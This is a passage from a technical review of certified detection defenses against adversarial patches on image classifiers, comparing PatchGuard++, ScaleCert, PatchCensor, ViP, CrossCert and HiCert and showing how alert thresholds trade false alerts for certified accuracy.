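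If the alert rule instead had no confidence condition, every disagreement would cause an alert, so the guarantee would still hold. But the detector would again raise false alerts over low-confidence predictions, and the certificate would exclude protected images.

### PatchGuard++ results by threshold

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, as Xiang and Mittal report them. Patches cover 2% of the image on ImageNette and ImageNet and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

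| τ | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.9% / 87.7% | 62.9% / 28.0% | 84.8% / 68.9% |
| 0.7 | 96.6% / 90.2% | 62.7% / 32.0% | 82.5% / 71.7% |
| 0.6 | 96.1% / 91.8% | 62.1% / 35.5% | 80.2% / 74.3% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% / 92.9% | 60.9% / 39.0% | 78.0% / 76.3% |
| 0.3 | not reported | 56.1% / 45.4% | not reported |

For ImageNette at τ = 0.5, the paper's introduction gives a certified accuracy of 92.2%, while its results table gives 92.9%.

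PatchGuard++ never changes the classifier's label, so the false alert rate can be calculated from clean accuracy and raw clean accuracy. The table below uses the raw clean accuracies from Huang and colleagues, 62.96% for ImageNet and 91.32% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 column is less certain because the source of its raw figure is unclear.

| τ | False alert rate, ImageNet | False alert rate, CIFAR-10 |
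|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 10.9% | not reported |

The same threshold has different effects on the two datasets. At τ = 0.8, PatchGuard++ raises almost no false alerts on ImageNet, but it certifies fewer than half of the images that it labels correctly without an alert. On CIFAR-10, it certifies about four-fifths of such images but has a false alert rate of 7%. One likely reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes over which a classifier can spread its confidence, so few predictions, correct or incorrect, exceed 0.8.

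The reported points also limit how much certified accuracy a lower threshold could add. As τ falls to zero, clean accuracy can only fall and certified accuracy can only rise, until the two are equal. That shared value must lie between 45.4% and 56.1% on ImageNet, and between 76.3% and 78.0% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, lowering τ below 0.5 can therefore add at most 1.7 points of certified accuracy.

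### How to compare two trade-off curves

A detector's best clean accuracy and its best certified accuracy belong to different settings. In Xiang and Mittal's results table, the best CIFAR-10 figures, shown in bold, are 92.4% clean accuracy and 77.6% certified accuracy, both for Minority Reports. But the setting with 92.4% clean accuracy certifies 43.8% of images, and the setting that certifies 77.6% has a clean accuracy of 78.8%.

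A fair comparison holds either clean or certified accuracy fixed and compares the other. Xiang and Mittal do this on ImageNet by comparing PatchGuard++ with PatchGuard, an earlier recovery method whose best version has a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0%. At τ = 0.5, PatchGuard++ is 6.3 points higher in clean accuracy and 13.0 points higher in certified accuracy. At τ = 0.3, it is only 1.5 points higher in clean accuracy but 19.4 points higher in certified accuracy. The second comparison comes closer to isolating the gain in certified accuracy because the clean accuracies are nearly equal, although part of that gain comes from guaranteeing only an alert where PatchGuard guarantees the correct label.

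Comparing two detectors at the same τ would be unfair. Minority Reports applies its threshold to an average of eight confidences, while PatchGuard++ applies its own to a single one, and classifiers can assign different confidences to equally good predictions.

On CIFAR-10, the two curves are closest at their low-threshold ends, where Minority Reports reaches 78.8% clean and 77.6% certified accuracy and PatchGuard++ reaches 78.0% and 76.3%. Minority Reports is ahead on both, but by little more than the variation between its random splits, and its certificates do not cover patches near the image edge.

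At a clean accuracy of 84.8%, PatchGuard++ certifies 68.9% of images. Minority Reports has no published result at that accuracy. A straight line between its two nearest points gives 69.7%, but the true curve may lie above or below that line, so the published figures do not establish which detector is better in this range. Above 90% clean accuracy, only Minority Reports has a published result, and it certifies 62.1% of images.

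### The trade-off on a stronger classifier

Xiang and colleagues plotted a fuller curve for Minority Reports in their PatchCleanser paper, using a vision transformer on ImageNet, 36 masks and patches covering 2% of the image. Their script for the plot uses a slightly different version of the detector that McCoyd and colleagues designed. It leaves out the 3×3 blocks and compares individual masked predictions with a threshold, as PatchGuard++ does, but masks pixels instead of features. Using individual predictions also avoids the gap at the edge of the image, because the proof needs only one mask that hides the whole patch.

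The script tests 20 thresholds, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. At zero, clean and certified accuracy are both 74.3%. The undefended transformer's accuracy is 84.8%, so the false alert rate is 12.4%. At a higher threshold, clean accuracy is about 84%, certified accuracy is about 60%, and the false alert rate is about 1%. Lowering the threshold from there to zero raises certified accuracy by roughly 14 points but makes false alerts about 12 times as frequent.

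## Results from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet and what produced the gains

On Xiang's leaderboard, PatchGuard++ (2021) certifies 49.8% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, and ViP (2022) certifies 74.6%, when both alert on any disagreement. Smaller mask sets reduced computation enough to make detection practical on large images, but most of the later rise came from better base models, the classifiers that label the whole image and its masked copies.

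### Why one-pixel steps stopped at small images

Minority Reports moves its mask one pixel at a time, which takes 676 classifications for a CIFAR-10 image. A 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image needs a 34-pixel mask, which has 191² = 36,481 positions, 54 times as many.

Han and colleagues put the processing time at about 49 seconds per image on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor, even with the work run in parallel. At that speed, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take four weeks.

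For the same patch, the strict agreement detector needs only 36 masks, about a thousandth of the number.

The first cheaper detectors did not certify more CIFAR-10 images than Minority Reports. The table gives published results for 2.4% patches.

| Detector | Clean accuracy without false alert | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports, lowest threshold | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 78.0% | 76.3% |
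| ScaleCert | 78.9% | 75.3% |
| PatchCensor, with further training | 88.3% | 88.3% |

PatchGuard++ and ScaleCert made detection computationally feasible on larger images but did not raise accuracy on small ones. Han and colleagues think that hiding or discarding part of an image does more harm to accuracy when the image is small. PatchCensor, the first of these detectors to use a vision transformer, was also the first to clearly outperform its predecessors.

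### What a smaller mask set costs

Xiang's leaderboard lists the strict agreement detector with four mask sets for 2% patches on ImageNet. All four entries use the same type of transformer and have a raw clean accuracy of 84.8%. The table combines those results with running times that Zhou and colleagues measured for HiCert, which classifies the same number of copies. The mask widths follow from the formula *m* = *p* + *s* − 1.

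| Masks | Mask width | Share of the image hidden | Time per image | Certified accuracy | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 pixels | 8.2% | 155 ms | 74.3% | 12.4% |
| 25 | 70 pixels | 9.8% | 106 ms | 73.7% | 13.1% |
| 16 | 80 pixels | 12.8% | 66 ms | 73.2% | 13.7% |
| 9 | 96 pixels | 18.4% | 39 ms | 71.2% | 16.0% |

Using 16 masks instead of 36 takes less than half the time and lowers certified accuracy by 1.1 points. Classifying the image once, with no detector, takes 4 ms.

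PatchCensor and ViP use more masks, 144 for 2% patches and 169 for the smallest ones. Li and colleagues report 0.92 seconds per image with 169 masks, or 5.4 ms per masked copy. Zhou and colleagues' 36-mask runs take 4.3 ms per copy, so most of the difference in speed comes from the number of copies. Replacing the 169 squares with 13 full-height bands cuts ViP's time to 0.11 seconds and lowers its certified accuracy for the smallest patches from 77.7% to 74.5%.

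### Discarding weak signals

ScaleCert reduces the number of copies by ignoring most of what an early layer of the network computes. Its base model on ImageNet is ResNet-50.

1. The first layer produces a grid of positions, each with many signals. ScaleCert adds up the signals at each position, keeps the strongest 10% to 20% of positions and sets the rest to zero.
2. It traces the surviving positions back to the pixels that can affect them. It skips every mask that misses those pixels.
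3. It merges masks that overlap heavily and classifies one copy for each mask that remains.
4. It alerts if a block of neighbouring masks all give the same label and that label differs from the whole image's. It also alerts if the majority label among the masked copies differs from the whole image's. Otherwise it treats a disagreement as noise and outputs the label.

Han and colleagues chose this design after comparing the first-layer signals of clean and patched images. In about 75% of patched images, the 200 strongest positions formed a single cluster, while in most clean images they formed several. The researchers then retrained the network to classify images from the remaining signals.

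ScaleCert's certified accuracy is 60.4% for patches covering 1% of the image and 55.4% for patches covering 2%. Across the settings Han and colleagues tried, certified accuracy for 2% patches ranged from 42.4% to 56.6%. The lowest result came from selecting signals in the network's second layer instead of its first, and the highest came from merging the masks down to 25 per image, which took 219 ms.

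Zhou and colleagues classify ScaleCert's guarantee as not deterministic. The surviving signals depend on the input image, so a patch can influence which copies ScaleCert tests. Han and colleagues offer a proof that covers patches inside and outside the surviving area. Zhou and colleagues reply that the ScaleCert paper shows that an attacker could break the selection step, but they do not say which result shows this.

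They may mean an experiment in which the attacker kept the patch's first-layer signals weak. Without this suppression, the attack fooled the classifier 85.6% of the time, and a detector that looked for concentrated strong signals was right 99.8% of the time. With moderate suppression, the attack still succeeded 76.5% of the time, and the detector's rate fell to 88.6%. The attack's success rate dropped sharply, to 7.9%, only when the attacker suppressed the signals strongly. The detector in this experiment was simpler than ScaleCert, so the result does not refute the proof, but it does show that an attacker can partly hide from the selection step without weakening the attack much.

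### Dropping squares from a transformer

PatchCensor makes its vision transformer ignore a block of squares instead of blanking out their pixels. Huang and colleagues chose transformers because earlier studies had found that they work well when blocks are missing. PatchCensor can therefore use an existing classifier without retraining it.

The PatchCensor paper reports two certified accuracies for 2% patches on ImageNet: 67.1% in the abstract and 69.4% in the main results table. Its detailed tables show why the two figures differ.

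| Figures | Raw clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Implied false alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 81.8% | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| With further training on masked images | 82.7% | 69.4% | 16.1% |
| As paired in the main results table | 81.8% | 69.4% | 15.2% |

The abstract's figures match those of the classifier without further training, except for a difference of 0.1 points. The main table takes its clean accuracy from that classifier but its certified accuracy from the retrained one, so the 15.2% is not the false alert rate of any system that Huang and colleagues tested.

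The CIFAR-10 half of the same table understates PatchCensor's lead because it compares PatchCensor without further training (84.1%) to the adapted version of Minority Reports with it (83.3%). PatchCensor leads by 88.3% to 83.3% when both have further training, and by 84.1% to 54.9% when neither does.

ViP detects single patches with the same masks and alert rule as PatchCensor. Li and colleagues changed the base model, so their results isolate its effect. All three models below are transformers of the "base" size, and none had further training for this task. The figures are for 2% patches on ImageNet.

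| Base model | Raw clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer (PatchCensor) | 81.8% | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| DeiT | 81.9% | 71.4% | 12.8% |
| MAE | 83.7% | 74.6% | 10.9% |

DeiT has almost the same clean accuracy as the original transformer, but its certified accuracy is 4.2 points higher. The MAE's certified accuracy is 7.4 points higher than the original's. If the false alert rate had stayed at 17.8%, the MAE's higher clean accuracy would have added only 1.6 of those points. The other 5.8 come from its labels changing less often when part of the image is missing.

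### Cross-checking two recovery methods

CrossCert compares the output of a modified PatchCleanser with that of a second recovery method, which splits the image into small pieces, classifies each piece and takes the majority label.

A patch can touch only a limited number of pieces, Δ. Each piece it touches can switch one vote from the leading label to a rival, so the majority is safe if its lead exceeds 2Δ. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, all five pieces vote "panda" and Δ is 2. An attacker can at most shift the result to three votes for "panda" and two for "cat".

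CrossCert certifies detection for an image if no patch position allows both of its methods to reach the same wrong label, subject to further conditions on when it may return a label without an alert. Neither method has to be safe on its own. Suppose a patch on a ship's funnel could change the first method's answer to "truck" but the second's only to "aeroplane". The two answers would then disagree, and CrossCert would alert.

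With a vision transformer, CrossCert has a raw clean accuracy of 81.7% and a certified accuracy of 64.8% for 2% patches on ImageNet. That is below PatchCensor and ViP, and CrossCert is also much slower because it runs two defenses. But for some images, it can guarantee that a patch will neither change the label nor trigger an alert.

### ImageNet results for 2% patches

The next table compares the detectors. "Strict" means that any disagreement causes an alert. The last two rows are strict agreement detectors that blank out pixels. The results in the first of these rows come from Xiang's leaderboard, and those in the second come from Zhou and colleagues' own runs.

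| Detector | Base model | Masked copies per image | Raw clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | BagNet-33 | none, masks features | 63.0% | 39.0% | 3.3% |
| PatchGuard++, strict | BagNet-33 | none, masks features | 63.0% | 49.8% | 21.0% |
| ScaleCert | ResNet-50 | fewer than 100 | about 74% | 55.4% | about 21% |
| PatchCensor | vision transformer | 144 | 81.8% | 67.2% | 17.8% |
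| PatchCensor, further training | vision transformer | 144 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 16.1% |
| ViP | MAE | 144 | 83.7% | 74.6% | 10.9% |
| CrossCert | vision transformer | two recovery methods | 81.7% | 64.8% | unknown |
| Strict agreement | vision transformer trained on masked images | 36 | 84.8% | 74.3% | 12.4% |
| Strict agreement | MAE | 36 | 82.5% | 69.3% | 16.0% |

HiCert is missing from the table because its higher certified accuracies include images on which it raises an alert.

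For the strict detectors, the false alert rate can be calculated from the two accuracies. This calculation doesn't work for the others. For PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.5, it would give 38% instead of 3.3%. ScaleCert also tolerates some disagreement, so its rate has to be calculated from its clean accuracy without false alert, 58.5%. The first calculation would give 25%. CrossCert alerts when two methods disagree, and its certified accuracy is a poor guide to how often that happens on clean images. In its most favourable ImageNet setting, 44.7% of images have a correct label and a guarantee of no alert, so the false alert rate there is at most about 45%.

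Comparing a new detector with an older one at a different alert threshold can exaggerate progress. Li and colleagues compare ViP's certified accuracy of 74.6% with 33.9% for PatchGuard++, a gap of almost 41 points. But ViP alerts on any disagreement, while the PatchGuard++ figure comes from a setting with few false alerts. When PatchGuard++ also alerts on any disagreement, its certified accuracy is 49.8%, and the gap is about 25 points.

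### How much the base model explains

Zhou and colleagues reran PatchGuard++'s alert rule with an MAE instead of BagNet-33, and applied 36 masks to pixels instead of masking features. The table compares the two versions for 2% patches on ImageNet, with Xiang's strict result for BagNet-33 in the last row.

| τ | Certified accuracy, BagNet-33 | False alert rate, BagNet-33 | Certified accuracy, MAE | False alert rate, MAE |
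|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 28.0% | 0.1% | 42.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | 32.0% | 0.4% | 51.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 35.5% | 1.4% | 57.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 39.0% | 3.3% | 61.4% | 5.6% |
| 0 (strict) | 49.8% | 21.0% | 69.3% | 16.0% |

At τ = 0.5, certified accuracy rises by 22.4 points, from 39.0% to 61.4%, but the false alert rate rises too. Comparing settings with similar false alert rates is fairer. BagNet-33 at τ = 0.5 and the MAE at τ = 0.6 both have a false alert rate of just over 3%, and the MAE's certified accuracy is 18.0 points higher.

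Much of that gain comes from labelling more images correctly. BagNet-33 certifies 62% of the images it labels correctly at τ = 0.5. If the MAE certified the same share, its higher raw clean accuracy would lift certified accuracy to 51%, which accounts for 12 of the 18 points gained. Under the strict rule, clean accuracy accounts for even more, about 15 of 19.5 points.

Clean accuracy matters much less among stronger classifiers. Zhou and colleagues also ran the strict agreement detector on three base models with the same 36 masks.

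| Base model | Parameters | Raw clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | 80.4% | 55.9% | 30.5% |
| Vision transformer | 86.6 million | 81.7% | 64.9% | 20.6% |
| MAE | 112 million | 82.5% | 69.3% | 16.0% |

The three models differ by only 2.1 points in raw clean accuracy but by 13.4 points in certified accuracy. All three use the same masks and alert rule, so the base model must account for the 13.4 points. The models differ in architecture, size and training, so the experiment cannot show which property is responsible.

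Model size alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Huang and colleagues tested three sizes of vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet images. The smallest, with 22 million parameters, had the highest certified accuracy but the lowest clean accuracy, at 80.5% compared with 82.2% for the largest. Huang and colleagues suspect that the larger models had overfitted. With so few images, chance could shift each figure by about three points, so the order of the three models is uncertain, but the results give no sign that larger transformers have higher certified accuracy.

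Training on masked images helps some models but not others. Xiang lists three base models with and without this training, again with 36 masks and the strict rule. ResMLP-S is a small network that divides the image into squares, as a transformer does, but combines them with simpler layers.

| Base model | Raw clean accuracy, ordinary training | Certified accuracy, ordinary training | Raw clean accuracy, masked training | Certified accuracy, masked training |
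|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.8% | 63.4% | 82.3% | 68.3% |
| ResMLP-S | 80.8% | 67.6% | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| Vision transformer | 84.5% | 72.8% | 84.8% | 74.3% |

ResNet-50 gains 4.9 points, the transformer 1.5 and ResMLP-S nothing. With ordinary training, ResMLP-S has a certified accuracy 4.2 points higher than ResNet-50's, even though its clean accuracy is two points lower.

Xiang's figures also weaken the case for the MAE as the best base model. His ordinary vision transformer certifies 72.8%, 7.9 points more than Zhou and colleagues' vision transformer and 3.5 points more than their MAE. His ResNet-50 certifies 7.5 points more than theirs. Both sets of results use the same mask set and alert rule, so different trained versions of one architecture can differ by as much as different architectures do.

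In 2021, ScaleCert's 55.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet was far ahead of earlier results. Without discarding any signals, plain strict detectors with ResNet-50 have since reached 55.9% in Zhou and colleagues' runs, 56.0% in Huang and colleagues' and 63.4% on Xiang's leaderboard. However, ScaleCert started from a weaker classifier. It certifies about 75% of the images that its network labels correctly, compared with 70%, 69% and 77% for the other three, so its pruning may have helped somewhat.

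### What the masks may contribute

The strict agreement detector with an MAE certifies 74.6% of images in Li and colleagues' paper but 69.3% in Zhou and colleagues'. Li and colleagues drop blocks 48 pixels wide from the transformer, while Zhou and colleagues blank out squares 64 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned their own MAE, which labels 82.5% of whole images correctly, compared with 83.7% for Li and colleagues' model. That difference in clean accuracy explains about one point of the 5.3-point gap in certified accuracy. The masks, the fine-tuning or both must explain the rest.

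With the original vision transformer, Huang and colleagues got 67.2% by dropping 48-pixel blocks, and Zhou and colleagues got 64.9% by blanking out 64-pixel squares. This 2.3-point gap also favours dropped blocks, but Xiang got 72.8% with blanked squares, which is higher than either result.

Mask width alone probably has a modest effect. With ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues used 144 square masks 48 pixels wide and reached 56.0%, while Zhou and colleagues used 36 square masks 64 pixels wide and reached 55.9%, although the trained models differ. Huang and colleagues also tried a transformer that divides the image into squares 32 pixels wide instead of 16. For a 32-pixel patch, this cuts the number of masks from 144 to 36 and widens each from 48 to 64 pixels. On 1,000 images, they found that both versions had similar certified accuracy and that the version with larger squares took much less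 computing time.

It is harder to tell whether a transformer does better with missing squares than with black ones. Zhou and colleagues treat PatchCensor, ViP and their own strict detector as one method because all three use the same alert rule, and they describe the results as comparable. Their detector's 69.3% nearly matches PatchCensor's 69.4% but is well below ViP's 74.6%, and of those two earlier results, only ViP's also uses an MAE. Running the same trained weights with both kinds of mask would separate the effect of the masks from that of the fine-tuning.

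## How certified accuracy can rise by alerting on clean images

Most of the gains described so far came from classifiers whose labels change less often under a mask. A detector can also raise its certified accuracy by alerting on more clean images, as HiCert does. At its highest tested threshold on ImageNet, HiCert certifies 82.4% of images, using a classifier that labels 82.5% correctly, but it also alerts on 83.4% of the correctly labelled clean images.

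### The detector that always alerts

In the limiting case, a detector alerts on every image. Every image then meets the definition of certified detection, so if images with alerts count toward certified accuracy, the detector's certified accuracy equals the classifier's raw clean accuracy. No detector using the same classifier can score higher, but this one is useless because it never outputs a label.

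*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* makes the same point about attacks that change a whole image slightly. A detector that rejects everything meets the paper's definition of a certified detector, so the paper reports the share of clean images rejected alongside the share of attacks caught. On CIFAR-10, two earlier detection rules caught every attack at all four strengths listed, but the share of clean images they rejected rose from 22% and 25% when set for the weakest attacks to 100% when set for the strongest.

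Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a detector as robust on an image only if it labels the clean image correctly without an alert and either rejects or correctly labels every attacked version. A detector that alerts on every image therefore scores zero.

His main theorem depends on this condition. The theorem shows that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that resists attacks half as large, although the conversion takes too much computation to be practical. The classifier takes its labels from nearby images that the detector accepts. A detector that always alerts accepts none, so it provides no labels.

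### How HiCert uses low confidence

The strict agreement detector cannot certify an image if even one masked prediction is wrong. Zhou and colleagues designed HiCert to certify many of these images, and they point out that labels alone are not enough to do so. A detector that uses only labels cannot distinguish a patched image whose labels all agree from a clean image whose labels all agree, so it would have to alert on both, and therefore on every image.

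HiCert also uses the classifier's confidence in each masked prediction. The classifier computes this anyway, so HiCert needs no more runs than the strict agreement detector.

HiCert alerts if any masked prediction differs from the label predicted for the whole image, or agrees with it but has confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies a clean image if every wrong masked prediction has confidence below τ. It therefore certifies every clean image that has no wrong masked predictions.

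To prove that the certificate works, take any harmful patched version *x′* of a certified image *x*, and let *k* be a mask that covers the patch. The masked images *x*ₖ and *x′*ₖ are identical, so the classifier gives them the same label and confidence. There are three cases.

1. The label under mask *k* is correct. The whole patched image has a wrong label, so the two labels differ and HiCert alerts.
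2. The label under mask *k* is wrong and differs from the label of the whole patched image. HiCert alerts because of the disagreement.
3. The label under mask *k* is wrong and matches the label of the whole patched image. The certificate guarantees that its confidence is below τ, so HiCert alerts because of the low confidence.

In the earlier ship example, the classifier labelled the clean photograph "truck" when the top right mask covered the funnel. Suppose this wrong prediction has a confidence of 0.4 and τ is 0.8. Even if a patch under that mask changes all the other labels to "truck", the confidence for the top right copy stays at 0.4, so HiCert alerts. The photograph can therefore have a certificate. But HiCert also alerts on the clean photograph, because "truck" under the top right mask disagrees with "ship" for the whole image.

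The same is true of every correctly labelled image that HiCert certifies and the strict agreement detector does not. Each has at least one masked prediction that differs from the correct label, which triggers an alert. The extra certificates therefore go only to images that already cause false alerts.

The confidence condition also creates new false alerts. If all the masked predictions for a clean image are correct but one has a confidence of 0.7, HiCert with τ = 0.8 raises an alert. The strict agreement detector would certify this image and output its label without an alert, so HiCert withholds the label without certifying an additional image.

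At τ = 0, HiCert is the strict agreement detector. At τ = 1, it alerts on every image, because the classifier's confidence is always below 1.

### What each extra certificate costs

The table shows Zhou and colleagues' results for ImageNet with the MAE, 36 masks and patches covering 2% of the image. The last column, calculated from the others, is the drop in clean accuracy without false alert divided by the rise in certified accuracy, both relative to the row above.

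| τ | Certified accuracy | False alert rate | Clean accuracy without false alert | Correct labels lost per certificate gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict agreement) | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% | – |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 30.9% | 57.0% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% | about 70 |

Raising τ from 0 to 0.5 withholds slightly less than one correct label for each new certificate. Above 0.5, the number of correct labels withheld per new certificate rises steeply, because few images are left to certify while many correct predictions have a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9. At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies 127 more images per 1,000 than the strict agreement detector, but it withholds 269 more correct labels.

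Zhou and colleagues emphasise that HiCert narrows the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for ViP. However, the two gaps measure different things. ViP alerts on any disagreement, so its gap consists of exactly the images that it labels correctly but alerts on. HiCert's gap leaves out false alerts, and by that measure the detector that always alerts would have no gap. At τ = 0.9, the setting that gives the 0.1-point gap, HiCert falsely alerts on 68.8% of all clean images.

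HiCert scores 42.4% by Tramèr's measure at τ = 0.8, while the strict agreement detector scores 69.3%. These scores count only images for which the certificate proves robustness. HiCert cannot score higher than the strict agreement detector at any threshold. If HiCert labels a clean image correctly without an alert, all the masked predictions are correct, so the strict agreement detector also certifies the image and raises no alert.

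### The exchange with PatchGuard++

HiCert and PatchGuard++ apply the same two tests to correctly labelled clean images, but with opposite results. The table compares them using the same classifier, masks and τ, and leaves out the rare cases where a confidence exactly equals τ.

| Test | Result of passing, HiCert | Result of passing, PatchGuard++ |
|---|---|---|
| Every masked prediction is correct with confidence above τ | no alert | certificate |
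| Every wrong masked prediction has confidence below τ | certificate | no alert |

An image that passes the first test also passes the second, because it has no wrong masked predictions. Both detectors certify it and output its label. If an image fails both tests, both detectors alert and neither certifies it. The detectors differ only on images that pass just the second test. HiCert alerts on these images and certifies them, while PatchGuard++ neither alerts on them nor certifies them.

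HiCert's certified accuracy therefore equals PatchGuard++'s clean accuracy without false alert, and PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy equals HiCert's clean accuracy without false alert. Zhou and colleagues note that the two detectors treat the same group of images in opposite ways, and their counts confirm that the accuracies swap. At τ = 0.8, 42.4% of ImageNet images have a correct label and pass both tests, and another 39.6% have a correct label and pass only the second, totaling 82.0%. At τ = 0.5, the shares are 61.4% and 16.5%, totaling 77.9%.

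| τ | Detector | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy without false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | HiCert | 82.0% | 42.4% |
| 0.8 | PatchGuard++ | 42.4% | 82.0% |
| 0.5 | HiCert | 77.9% | 61.4% |
| 0.5 | PatchGuard++ | 61.4% | 77.9% |

The trade-off curves of PatchGuard++ and HiCert, with certified accuracy plotted against clean accuracy without false alert, are mirror images that meet at the strict agreement detector. Compared with that detector, PatchGuard++ raises fewer alerts but certifies fewer images, while HiCert does the reverse. Zhou and colleagues' main table lists raw clean accuracy, which is 82.5% for both methods, so it shows HiCert's 39.6-point lead in certified accuracy at τ = 0.8 but not PatchGuard++'s equal lead in clean accuracy without false alert.

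The exchange also lets us calculate HiCert's results from older ones. With BagNet-33 on ImageNet, Xiang and Mittal reported a clean accuracy of 60.9% and a certified accuracy of 39.0% for PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.5. Applying HiCert's rules to the same masked predictions would give a certified accuracy of 60.9% and a clean accuracy without false alert of 39.0%, even though the classifier would be no better at coping with masks.

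This trade-off does not apply to mislabelled images. At τ = 0.8, out of every 1,000 clean images, PatchGuard++ mislabels 172 without an alert, compared with 11 for HiCert.

### False alerts with larger patches and other datasets

HiCert's certified accuracy holds up best against large patches. For patches wider than 32 pixels, though, Zhou and colleagues report certified accuracy but no false alert rates. They also give none for CIFAR-100 or traffic signs. The exchange fills these gaps, because they ran PatchGuard++ on the same classifiers with the same masks and threshold. Its certified accuracy equals HiCert's clean accuracy without false alert, so

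HiCert's false alert rate = 1 − PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy / raw clean accuracy.

The next table gives results at τ = 0.8. Zhou and colleagues report the false alert rates for HiCert and the strict agreement detector for 32-pixel patches on ImageNet. The other false alert rates are calculated.

| Dataset and classifier | Patch width | Certified accuracy, HiCert | False alert rate, HiCert | Certified accuracy, strict | False alert rate, strict |
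|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MAE | 16 pixels | 82.1% | 45.3% | 71.7% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, MAE | 32 pixels | 82.0% | 48.6% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| ImageNet, MAE | 112 pixels | over 73% | 73.6% | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-100, MAE | 35 pixels | 88.4% | 42.4% | 75.0% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 16 pixels | 87.4% | 17.7% | 81.7% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 112 pixels | 54.8% | 63.1% | 41.3% | 55.3% |
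| Traffic signs, MAE | 32 pixels | 91.7% | 44.5% | 74.3% | 23.8% |

On ImageNet, HiCert's certified accuracy falls by less than nine points as the patch width grows from 16 to 112 pixels, while its false alert rate rises from 45% to 74%. At 112 pixels, it labels only 22% of clean images correctly without an alert, compared with 47% for the strict agreement detector. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that HiCert is less sensitive to patch size than its rivals holds for its certified accuracy, but not for the share of clean images it labels correctly without an alert.

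The false alert rate also depends on the classifier. For 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, HiCert certifies 73.6% of images with the vision transformer and 70.1% with ResNet-50, and the exchange gives false alert rates of 29% and 43% respectively. Zhou and colleagues print the vision transformer and ResNet-50 figures the other way round for both HiCert and PatchGuard++, almost certainly by mistake. As printed, PatchGuard++ would certify 57.8% of images with ResNet-50, more than the strict agreement detector's 55.9%. This is impossible because PatchGuard++ requires everything that the strict agreement detector does, as well as high confidence.

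### The safety case for more alerts

Zhou and colleagues argue that safety should come before convenience in critical systems. They cite nuclear power plants, which interrupt production for maintenance, and earthquake warning systems, which tolerate many false alarms. They also describe a checkpoint where a classifier identifies items and staff inspect less closely when there is no alert. A missed attack there could let a disguised revolver pass as a tin-opener, while a false alert leads to an extra inspection.

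For such a system, labels that come without an alert must be reliable. The false silent ratio, which is the share of mislabelled clean images that trigger no alert, partly measures this reliability. The table shows the ratio for ImageNet, along with silent accuracy and the number of labels each detector passes without an alert per 1,000 clean images.

| Detector | False silent ratio | Silent accuracy | Correct labels passed | Wrong labels passed |
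|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 98.3% | 82.7% | 820 | 172 |
| Strict agreement | 37.9% | 91.3% | 693 | 66 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 21.3% | 94.3% | 614 | 37 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 6.1% | 97.5% | 424 | 11 |

Compared with the strict agreement detector, HiCert at τ = 0.8 withholds 55 more wrong labels and 269 more correct ones, or about five correct labels for each wrong one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much trouble an alert causes the user.

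HiCert can also certify mislabelled images, which certified accuracy does not count. At τ = 0.8, it certifies about two-thirds of the mislabelled ImageNet images, whereas the strict agreement detector certifies almost none. Once HiCert certifies a mislabelled image, no allowed patch can remove its alert, as happened with the cliff warning sign. PatchGuard++ certified none of the mislabelled images at any threshold tested, so this advantage is separate from the trade of more alerts on clean images for higher certified accuracy.

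At τ = 0.8, HiCert alerts on 94% of mislabelled clean images and 49% of correctly labelled ones, so it does not alert indiscriminately, an objection that Zhou and colleagues anticipate. But as τ rises, an alert becomes weaker evidence of a wrong label. Among clean images with an alert, 45% are mislabelled for the strict agreement detector, 29% for HiCert at τ = 0.8 and 20% for HiCert at τ = 0.9. Among all clean images, 17.5% are mislabelled, so an alert at τ = 0.9 is only slight evidence that the label is wrong.

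Zhou and colleagues suggest a threshold τ such as 0.8 for safety-critical systems and a lower one where false alerts matter more. When they varied τ in steps of 0.01, the false alert rate changed little up to τ = 0.4, rose steadily between 0.4 and 0.8, and climbed sharply above that. HiCert's advantage over the strict agreement detector is clearest around τ = 0.5, where it passes 44% fewer wrong labels and 11% fewer correct ones.

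### The attack test

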